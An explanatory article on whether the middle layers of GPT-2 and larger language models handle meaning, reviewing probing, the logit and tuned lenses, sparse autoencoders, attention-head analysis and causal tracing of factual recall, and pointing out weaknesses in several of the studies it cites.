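# Semantic processing in the middle layers of GPT-2 and of larger language models

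## What does it mean to say that a layer handles meaning?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers with the same design but different learned weights. In a common account, the first layers handle the forms of words, the middle layers handle the meaning of the text, and the last layers handle the choice of the next word.

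Researchers have tested this account most directly on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Its weights are public, it is small by present standards, and it comes in four sizes.

### GPT-2 and its layers

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four models of the same design, trained to predict the next token on about 8 million web documents. OpenAI later corrected the paper's parameter counts, from 117 million to 124 million for the smallest model and from 345 million to 355 million for the next, so studies of "GPT-2 (117M)" and "GPT-2 (124M)" concern the same network.

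| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers in each vector | Middle third of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 12 | 768 | 5–8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | 9–16 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 1,280 | 13–24 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 1,600 | 17–32 |

The table counts layers from 1. Many papers count from 0, so their "layer 11" is the last layer of GPT-2 small. A layer's relative depth is its number, counted from 1, divided by the number of layers in the model, which allows comparisons between models of different sizes.

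Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. GPT-2 is a decoder, which means that attention at one position reaches only that position and earlier ones. Write $h_0(i)$ for the starting vector of the token at position $i$, the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Layer $\ell$ then does the following, where LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling that GPT-2 applies at the input of each part:

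$$a_\ell(i) = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1}(1)), \dots, \mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1}(i))\big)$$

$$m_\ell(i) = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1}(i) + a_\ell(i))\big)$$

$$h_\ell(i) = h_{\ell-1}(i) + a_\ell(i) + m_\ell(i)$$

After the last layer $L$, the model normalises $h_L(i)$ once more and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities.

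The plus signs in the third line mean that a layer adds to the vector and never replaces it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and points out that whatever one layer writes there stays unless a later layer deletes it. The vector after layer 9 is therefore the starting vector plus eighteen others, two from each layer so far.

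Information that persists in the residual stream may no longer be recoverable. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer and about 37,000 in total, all writing to the same 768 dimensions. They also saw hints that some neurons delete information, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

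### Readable, computed, used

Semantic information is information about what a text means, as opposed to its spelling, word order or grammar. "Layer 7 handles meaning" can mean that one can read this information from the vector after layer 7, that layer 7 computes it, or that the model's output depends on it at layer 7. None of these claims implies another.

Suppose that when GPT-2 small processes "The river had damaged the bank", attention in layer 4 brings information about "river" to the position of "bank", and the MLP in layer 4 then writes the riverside sense of "bank" into the residual stream. A classifier applied after layer 9 can recover this sense, although layer 9 did nothing to establish it. The output may not depend on the sense either. If the next word is going to be "and" whichever sense "bank" has, the later layers may not use it.

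A layer can also compute a word's sense without making it easy to read out. Layer 4 might write the sense in a form that a simple classifier misses but that later layers, which are more complicated functions, can use. The model's output would then depend on information that the classifier failed to find. If altering the vector after layer 9 changes the model's predictions, that doesn't show that layer 9 computed the sense, because the predictions may change only because the edit also alters what layer 4 wrote.

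### What each tool can test

Most claims about layers and meaning rest on probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a property, such as the sense of a word, from one layer's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers train one probe per layer and compare their scores on text the probes have not seen. These scores measure only how well a probe can predict the property from each layer's activations, and a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the layer encodes.

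Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and trained the probe to predict that tag wherever the word occurred. No language model can have learned these random tags in training, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags are little evidence about ELMo.

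The same correction can change which layer ranks higher. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Selectivity also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because it gives a word such as "love" one fixed random tag, though in real text the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution is therefore pure memorisation, and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the control score measures the representation as well as the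 probe. This means that keeping word identity accessible lowers a layer's selectivity, whatever else the layer holds. It seems safest to compare layers on both accuracy and selectivity.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector $h_\ell(i)$, computing $\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell(i))\,W_U$, and shows which next token the model would favour if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This also tests readability, but only for information that already has the form of a next-token prediction. The riverside sense of "bank" could be fully present after layer 5 even if the logit lens shows nothing resembling it.

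To test whether the output depends on an activation, researchers have to change the activation. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts, replace an activation in one run with its value from the other, and measure the change in output. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) write the patched output as $\mathcal{M}(x \mid A \leftarrow A(x'))$, the output on text $x$ when activation $A$ has the value it took on text $x'$. For example, $x$ could be the river sentence and $x'$ could be "The lawsuit had damaged the bank", which differs in one word and calls for the other sense of "bank".

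What a patch tests depends on what it replaces. Replacing the whole residual stream at the position of "bank" after layer 9 tests whether the output depends on anything the stream carries there, whether it came from earlier layers or was added by layer 9. Replacing only $m_9$, the output of that layer's MLP, tests the layer's own contribution. Replacing the stream at every position is uninformative, because the model then gives exactly the output for $x'$, whichever layer is patched.

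The direction of the swap also matters. Putting an activation from the river run into the lawsuit run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the river reading. The reverse swap tests whether the river run needs its original activation. If two layers supply the same information, either may be enough to produce the reading, so replacing the activation at only one of them may not change it.

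Ablation removes a component, or sets its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the outputs of both parts of layer $\ell$ are set to zero, $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$ and the model skips the layer. A large drop in performance shows that the model's output depends on the layer, but not that the layer's contribution was semantic. Setting an output to zero can also do damage just because later layers then receive a vector unlike any in training, a problem that using averages reduces. A small drop is ambiguous too, since other layers may compensate for the missing one.

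A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a small number of active features. In its common form it computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$ and reconstructs $\hat h = W_d f + b_d$. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of $f$, so that most entries of $f$ are zero for any given token. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports that the method extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Finding a feature for riversides at some layer is evidence that this property can be read from that layer, and the method has the advantage that nobody had to choose the property in advance. Testing whether the output depends on the feature requires switching it off or on.

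None of these tools can show by itself that a layer computes something. To show that, researchers need to find that the information is hard to read before the layer and easy to read after it, that the layer's own output carries the information, and that intervening on the layer's inputs changes that output in the predicted way. Studies that do all of this are much rarer than studies that train probes.

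### Reducing a profile to one number

A probe study yields one score per layer, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and authors usually summarise the profile. The peak layer is the layer with the highest score:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell s_\ell$$

The centre of mass is the average relative depth of all layers, weighted by their scores:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\ell/L)\, s_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell}$$

Both can mislead. The following accuracies are invented, for a semantic task on a 12-layer model:

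| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .60 | .66 | .72 | .78 | .83 | .86 | .87 | .86 | .86 | .86 | .85 | .82 |

Accuracy peaks at layer 7, at a relative depth of 58%, so a paper could fairly report that it is highest in the middle of the model. But of the .27 rise in accuracy from layer 1 to layer 7, .23, or 85%, occurs by layer 5. Layer 7 leads layers 6, 8, 9 and 10 by a single percentage point, which is about the standard error of one accuracy measured on 1,000 test sentences, so a new sample could easily move the peak to layer 10.

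The centre of mass is steadier but less informative. It is 0.57 for this profile and 0.54 for a flat profile, which has the same score at every layer. The scores are all fairly high, so the weights are nearly equal and the average is near the middle almost regardless of what the model does. The flat value also depends on the number of layers. It equals $(L+1)/(2L)$, which falls from 0.54 for 12 layers to 0.51 for 48. That change is larger than the difference between the invented profile and a flat one, so a comparison of GPT-2 small with GPT-2 XL could show an apparent shift towards the early layers that comes only from the number of layers.

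One can also average the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the accuracy it adds over the previous one. For the invented profile, this average over the layers up to the peak is 3.9, a relative depth of 0.32, which is in the first third of the model. One can therefore describe the same profile as "middle" or "early", depending on whether one measures where accuracy is high or where it grows.

### Where the expectation came from

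The idea of an ordered stack comes in large part from two 2019 studies of BERT, a model from Google. BERT is an encoder. It processes the whole text at once and is trained to fill in masked words.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe received a weighted sum of all the layers, with weights that it learned during training, and the average layer number under those weights gave a "center of gravity" for the task. As a second measure they let probes use layers 0 to $\ell$ only (0 being the input vectors), raised $\ell$ step by step, and averaged the layer numbers weighted by the gain at each step:

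$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

On both measures, parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions, at roughly the same relative depths.

The two measures gave different absolute positions, much as they do for the invented profile. In the 24-layer model, the gains were mostly largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that the weights come from the training data alone and may not reflect a layer's importance on unseen text.

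The information for semantic tasks was mostly spread across the layers. The weights for relations between nouns and for semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant acted deliberately) were close to uniform. Tenney and colleagues also warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed each layer of the 12-layer BERT on ten tasks. They summarize their results as surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top, whereas the popular account puts meaning in the middle.

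Their scores only partly fit the summary. Among the five tasks they class as semantic, scores peak at layer 12 for recognising a randomly replaced noun or verb, layer 9 for detecting swapped clauses, layer 6 for the number of the subject (singular or plural) and layer 7 for the number of the object. Many linguists would count the two number tasks at least partly as grammar. The score for tense peaks at 90.0% at layer 9, but is already 89.5% at layer 5.

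The method Jawahar and colleagues used also does not carry over to GPT-2 unchanged. They took most of their readings from a special marker at the start of the text, which in an encoder such as BERT can gather information from the whole sentence. In a decoder such as GPT-2, the first position receives information only from itself. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, nevertheless used the BERT studies to predict that GPT-2 small processes sentiment in context in its middle layers, but rejected the prediction after patching all twelve layers. Studies of GPT-2 disagree on the wider question of whether its middle layers handle meaning.

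## What can be read from each layer of GPT-2?

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. An intermediate vector could therefore resemble the input token, the next token or neither, and the logit lens can show how far a layer has moved from the current token towards the next one.

### Next-token guesses in GPT-2 XL

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens and applied it to GPT-2 XL, numbering the model's 48 layers from 0 to 47. Its main example is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top guesses are sometimes nonsense. In later layers they are words with the right part of speech or register, and later still they are good guesses, though some of these phases are missing at some positions. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses include "enormous"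 and "massive". After "an aut", the top guess first completes the word as "autoreceptor" and later as "autoregressive".

According to nostalgebraist, a "pretty good guess" forms somewhere in the middle of the network, and the later layers refine it. nostalgebraist bases this on the rank of the model's eventual top choice among all 50,257 tokens, which in most cases is already high by the middle layers. The ranks come from plots of a few short texts, 20 tokens in the main example, and not from an average over a large sample. At the last layer the lens reproduces the model's own output exactly, so its agreement with that output can't peak in the middle. The lens can show how early the agreement arises.

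Sometimes the lens agrees with the model's final prediction only very late. In a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word low until the last few layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurs, the lens ranks it unusually high throughout the layers, so the information was already available there. In a text that repeated the same passage word for word, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

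The vector after the very first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input token, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The post's author had expected the early layers to resemble the input, with a gradual switch around the middle. Two readers pointed out that this comparison exaggerates the jump away from the input, since KL divergence isn't symmetric. With the input as the reference point, the jump is still there but much smaller, and the input token often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of this size.

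It is hard to say how much of what can be read from each layer concerns meaning. A model can guess that an adjective follows "GPT-3, an" from grammar alone, but to guess "enormous" it needs some information about GPT-3 or the kind of text it is processing. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the early layers of large language models mostly predict frequent tokens, which are statistical guesses based on little context. Predictions of function words such as "the" and "of" settle early, while those of content words and recalled facts settle later. If GPT-2 behaves the same way, the tokens that depend most on meaning settle in later layers than a typical token does.

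### The tuned lens

The logit lens ignores everything that later layers would add. In the notation of the previous section, the final vector is

$$h_L(i) = h_\ell(i) + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \big(a_k(i) + m_k(i)\big)$$

and the lens replaces the whole sum with zero. Suppose the later layers add roughly the same large vector whatever the text. The intermediate vector lacks that addition, so the lens gives skewed guesses even if the layer has all the information it needs.

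Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the skew in the logit lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-2. They compared the average probability that the lens and the final layer gave each token, and found a divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, diverge by only 0.0068 bits. They also found that the directions in which activations vary drift from layer to layer, so the final output step may decode an early vector incorrectly.

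Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

The tuned lens learns to match the model's own final distribution rather than the true next token, which makes the lens less likely to learn things that the model itself doesn't represent. It is still a trained probe with a good deal of capacity, since each layer's correction has about 590,000 parameters for GPT-2 small. As a check, Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the tuned lens from the model's activations, and found that these directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

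The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in all the model families Belrose and colleagues tested. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens does, so most of the apparent lack of information in those layers was due to the logit lens. They say that the logit lens works "reasonably well" for GPT-2, so the 2020 logit lens results for that model are probably still broadly right. The least reliable result is the nonsense in the first layers, which may only mean that those layers store information in a form the output matrix can't decode.

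### Attention outputs in GPT-2 small

Unlike the two lenses, sparse autoencoders can find concepts that never appear as a candidate next word. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each autoencoder decomposes the output of its layer's attention, not the whole residual stream.

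The attention part of each layer consists of 12 heads, which work in parallel and can each attend to different tokens. Kissane and colleagues laid the 12 head outputs end to end and trained the autoencoder on the resulting vector. Each feature direction $d_i$ then splits into 12 slices, one per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how strongly head $k$ writes feature $i$:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

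For each of the model's 144 heads, one of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest scores by hand.

Their summary is that features become more abstract in the middle-layer heads and less so in the late layers, which sounds like the common account. Their layer-by-layer list gives a different impression:

| Layer (from 0) | Relative depth | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.08–0.33 | Single tokens, pairs of adjacent tokens; some specific verbs and fragments of names |
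| 4 | 0.42 | More complex grammar, families of related verbs, some descriptions of entities |
| 5–6 | 0.50–0.58 | Copying from earlier repetitions; otherwise harder to interpret |
| 7–8 | 0.67–0.75 | Reasoning and justification, time and distance, specific actions |
| 9 | 0.83 | Some of the most complex concepts |
| 10 | 0.92 | Counterfactuals, timing, claims about physical or spatial properties |
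| 11 | 1.00 | Mostly grammatical adjustments and completions of token pairs |

The summary and the list are compatible only because Kissane and colleagues count layers 4 to 9, half of the model, as the middle. Abstraction is still rising in the middle third (layers 4 to 7 in their numbering), and the two layers at the centre are among the least clear. The most complex concepts are in layers 9 and 10, and the decline that Kissane and colleagues describe happens almost entirely at layer 11.

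The early layers also have some semantic features. In layer 0, the researchers found features that respond to contexts about cars, Apple products and solar power, and in layer 1, features for nouns related to refugees, gender and film. These features may depend on little more than a few telling words nearby, but they still relate to the text's topic.

How complex a feature seems is a matter of judgement, and the ten top-scoring features are a small sample of what a head does. The method also misses anything that several heads write together. Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten top features that all seemed related, so about 90% of heads appear to do at least two different things. Kissane and colleagues also replaced attention outputs with the autoencoders' reconstructions in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Performance held up for layers 1 to 6, but the reconstructions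 had noticeable errors in layer 0 and from layer 7 on. They suspect that late layers contain many rare features, such as one for each name, that the autoencoders did not learn.

They also report how many of 30 randomly chosen features per layer a person could interpret. The average is about 90% for layers 0 to 3, 81% for layers 4 to 7 and 70% for layers 8 to 11. This ranking of the layers is nearly the reverse of their ranking by abstraction, presumably because a feature for the word "of" is easy to recognise. The share of interpretable features is therefore a poor guide to which layers represent meaning.

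### Attention heads in GPT-2 XL

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, examined attention heads without running the model on any text. Their method, MAPS, multiplies the matrix $W_{VO}$, which determines what a head writes when it attends to a token, by the model's input and output matrices:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,W_U$$

Here $E$ holds one input vector per token. The entry of $M$ for tokens $s$ and $t$ estimates how strongly the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. A head that maps countries to capitals should have a high entry for the pair "France" and "Paris". For GPT-2, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries per head, so one has to choose which to examine.

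One way is to start from a known relation $R$ with a list $D_R$ of token pairs, and to compute the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in the row for $s$, written $m_s$:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\big]$$

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations and counted a head as implementing a relation if the share reached 15%. They used $k = 10$ for most relations in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL and the other models, most of the heads that reached the threshold were in the middle and upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of these heads implemented relations from more than one of the four categories (knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying).

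To find functions that nobody had listed in advance, they took the 30 tokens that each head amplifies most, along with the five tokens to which the head maps each of them most strongly, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. They did this for all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 60% to 96% of the heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, and for 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. In a sample checked by people, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

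Elhelo and Geva classified 107 described heads and found that 38% had a semantic function, such as extending a period of time from day to month or from month to year. Another 36% had an algorithmic function, such as capitalising a word, and 26% had a linguistic one, such as completing a word from its first piece. Most of the heads counted in the percentages per layer therefore do something other than handle meaning.

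The low figure for early layers is also ambiguous, because MAPS detects only functions that map one vocabulary token to another. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers may instead compute general-purpose features for later layers to use. The first layers of GPT-2 XL therefore look uninformative in MAPS for much the same reason as in the logit lens, so the two results shouldn't count as independent evidence.

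The evidence is stronger for the middle and upper layers because Elhelo and Geva compared their estimates with what heads output when the model reads short prompts. The estimates correlated strongly with the outputs for most relations, though in GPT-2 XL the correlation sometimes weakened considerably when a head could attend to the rest of the prompt. Removing heads also had the expected effect. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads reduced accuracy on capital cities from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it only to 95%.

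### Telling tasks apart

A probe can predict a property of the whole text. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell whether a prompt was about sentiment, addition or a factual question. The classifier's input was the average of the layer's vectors over all token positions. They compared GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and distilgpt2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2.

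Accuracy rose steadily with depth in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it climbed sharply after the midpoint and approached 90% in the final layers. For distilgpt2, Raja and Vats report a peak "around layers 5–6", which they describe as the middle layers, followed by a plateau or decline. But distilgpt2 has only six layers, so layers 5 and 6 are its last two, and there is no later layer in which accuracy could decline. Unless the layers are numbered differently, the only result here that seems to support a peak in the middle layers shows one at the end of the network.

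The scores are inconsistent. In a separate test on the final layer alone, with what seems to be the same task and the same kind of classifier, the averages were 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for GPT-2 small and 73% for GPT-2 medium. The 73% is hard to reconcile with the score of nearly 90% in the final layers of the same model. The averages also don't support the paper's claim that scores improve consistently with size, since distilgpt2 is smaller than GPT-2 small but scored higher.

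Task identity is also only loosely related to meaning. A classifier can recognise an addition prompt from its digits and a factual question from its question mark. Raja and Vats did not use a control task like Hewitt and Liang's to estimate how much of the accuracy comes from such cues. Their result is better evidence that the type of prompt remains easy to read from late layers than that meaning accumulates there.

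### A proposal for fixed boundaries

*Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) makes the most specific claim about GPT-2, dividing it into three groups of layers. It assigns layers 0–2 to local choices such as words and syntax, layers 3–8 to sentence and paragraph structure, and layers 9–12 to global properties such as topic and genre. A companion paper, *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment* (Zhang and Dong, 2025), gives the same boundaries.

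Both papers describe the model as having 1.5 billion parameters, which matches GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. But the layer numbers, 0 to 12, fit the 12 layers of GPT-2 small if 0 is the input vector. The papers' split of 25%, 50% and 25% fits 12 layers but not the 13 numbers listed. The boundaries therefore most likely apply to GPT-2 small, and the middle group covers relative depths of 0.25 to 0.67 or 0.33 to 0.75, depending on what layer 0 is.

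The best evidence for the boundaries is a jump in the KL divergence between the activations of neighbouring layers, from 9.1 to 19.6 at the step from layer 2 to layer 3 and from 6.7 to 17.9 at the step from layer 8 to layer 9. Something seems to change at these steps, but the jumps don't show that the level of meaning changes. Belrose and colleagues found that two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate comparisons between its layers, and that without them the activations change smoothly with depth. A few such dimensions in GPT-2 could produce similar jumps.

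The other evidence is weaker:

- Average attention distance, the number of tokens by which attention reaches back, rises from 12.5 at layer 0 to 36.2 at layer 12. Zhang and Dong describe a continuous rise, so the boundaries come from their cut-offs at 15 and 30.
- They cite drops in mutual information (how much one layer's activations reveal about the next layer's) at both boundaries, but their appendix says that the estimates for GPT-2 are partly zero, probably because the estimator failed.
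- Probes for topic and genre improve from 0.32 to 0.53 with a late gain. This agrees with a late peak for global properties, but the best score is still low. BERT scores above 0.82.
- Amplifying the activations of the local group raises the diversity of GPT-2's vocabulary by 7.3%, and amplifying those of the global group raises it by 7.4%. An effect that is almost the same for both groups says little about specialisation.

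The algorithm in *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment* would also find three groups in any model, because it gives every layer a boundary score and selects the two highest. It doesn't test whether two boundaries describe the model better than one, four or none. The jumps are worth following up, but they don't establish layers 3 to 8 as a semantic or structural stage.

### Why the peaks differ

Across these studies, the early layers come out weakest on measures related to meaning, and the strongest layers are often later than the middle third:

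| Study | Model | What it reads | Where the measure is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist | XL | Residual stream at one position, as a next-token guess | Last layer by construction; good guesses from around the middle |
| Kissane and colleagues | Small | Attention outputs | Layers 9–10 of 0–11 |
| Elhelo and Geva | XL | Weights of attention heads | Middle and upper layers, but not the last |
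| Raja and Vats | Small, medium | Residual stream averaged over positions | Final layers |
| Zhang and Dong | Probably small | Layer activations, for topic and genre | Late layers |

The layer where a property is easiest to read depends partly on the property. A feature for cars can arise from one or two words, so it can appear in layer 0, while a feature for counterfactual statements depends on how several words relate to each other. Both can be called "semantic", but they need not be easiest to read at the same layer. The choice of property also affects other ways of reading GPT-2, including probes for semantic roles, clusters of autoencoder features and predictions of a listener's brain activity.

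Token position matters because the model uses the final layer's output at each position to predict the next token. Information about the current word may become harder to read at that word's position in the last layers, while becoming easier to read at a later position where it helps with prediction. In the "plasma" text, probing at the first "plasma" and at the position before the second could lead to opposite conclusions about which layers represent the word.

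Averaging over positions removes much of what is specific to single words and keeps what the positions share, such as topic or format. It can also favour the last layers, because they encode predictions of the next token. In an addition prompt, many of these predictions are digits or arithmetic signs, so a classifier could recognise the task from them alone, which has little to do with understanding the text.

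A probe on the residual stream can detect what any earlier layer wrote, while an attention output contains only what one layer adds. This could explain why Kissane and colleagues find that abstraction falls at the last layer of GPT-2 small, while Raja and Vats find that accuracy rises throughout the same model.

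## Does GPT-2 recall facts in its middle layers?

The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain the information GPT-2 needs to complete it with "Seattle", so some layer has to retrieve that information from the model's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, concluded that MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL play a decisive part in this retrieval. Their evidence comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching, rather than from probes or lenses. Later work supports much of their account, but the layers involved are lower than "middle" suggests, and the MLPs do only part of the retrieval.

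### Causal tracing on one prompt

The Space Needle prompt has seven tokens, since GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". With its 48 layers, GPT-2 XL computes 336 vectors $h_\ell(i)$ for the prompt, one per layer and position. Causal tracing uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the researchers store all 336 vectors and the probability that the model gives to "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors $h_0(i)$ of the four subject tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". This hides much of the information about which building the prompt names, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
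3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite one vector, such as the one at "le" after layer 15, with its clean value. The model computes everything after that as usual. Attention in later layers can bring information from the clean vector to "downtown", where the model predicts the next word. The vectors at "The", "Space" and "Need" remain corrupted.

They repeat the restored run for every layer and position. Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h_\ell(i)}(o)$ for its probability when $h_\ell(i)$ has its clean value again. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one vector are

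$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}_\ell(i) = P_{*,\,h_\ell(i)}(o) - P_*(o)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a nearly identical prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some vector raised the probability to 0.4, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.399.

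Prompts differ in length, so one can't average over position 4 or position 7. Meng and colleagues average over positions with the same role $r$, such as the last token of the subject. If $i_n(r)$ is the position with that role in prompt $n$, the average indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{AIE}_\ell(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{IE}^{(n)}_\ell\big(i_n(r)\big)$$

For GPT-2 XL they used 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each.

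### Effect sizes in GPT-2 XL

The noise lowers the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Meng and colleagues put the average total effect at 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effects are at two places, the last token of the subject and the last token of the prompt:

| What the researchers restore | Position | Layer (from 0) | Relative depth | Average indirect effect |
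|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream vector | Last subject token | 15 | 0.33 | 8.7 points |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | Last subject token | Centred on 17 | 0.38 | 6.6 points |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 0.69 | 8.0 points |

The 8.0 is the restored probability, 16.5%, minus the corrupted one. The table omits the residual stream at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where a large effect is unavoidable because the model computes its prediction from there.

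A single vector at the last subject token, "le", recovers almost half of the lost probability. Meng and colleagues had not expected such a strong effect at a position well before the model has to answer. One likely reason for the effect is that "le" is the first position from which a decoder can attend to the whole name.

The peak is at the 16th of 48 layers, the last layer of the first third. Meng and colleagues call this region the middle, and the window of MLP outputs, which covers relative depths of 0.29 to 0.48, extends into the middle third. But anyone who cites the result as evidence for a semantic stage halfway up the model is placing the effect in later layers than the ones where it was measured.

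The 8.7-point effect is also not entirely certain. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues give the restored probability at the same peak as 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. They also give 15.0% for the MLP outputs, where it matches the reported effect, so the figure for the single vector may be a mistake.

The useful information in the vector at layer 15 may come from earlier layers. To find out what the MLPs contribute, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs for the last subject token at their corrupted values, then restored residual stream vectors as before. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no similar gap.

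This suggests that the early vector at "le" mainly identifies the building, and that the MLPs above it add the information the model needs to name the city. The experiment comes closer than most studies of GPT-2's layers to testing where the model computes something. It doesn't show that the MLPs write "Seattle" in particular, since they could write many properties of the building, from which later layers select the city.

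Some individual cases also differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive vectors are at "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" they are at "Mitsubishi". When GPT-2 XL predicts where Madame de Montesson died, it seems to rely mainly on the word "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her.

### Noise and windows

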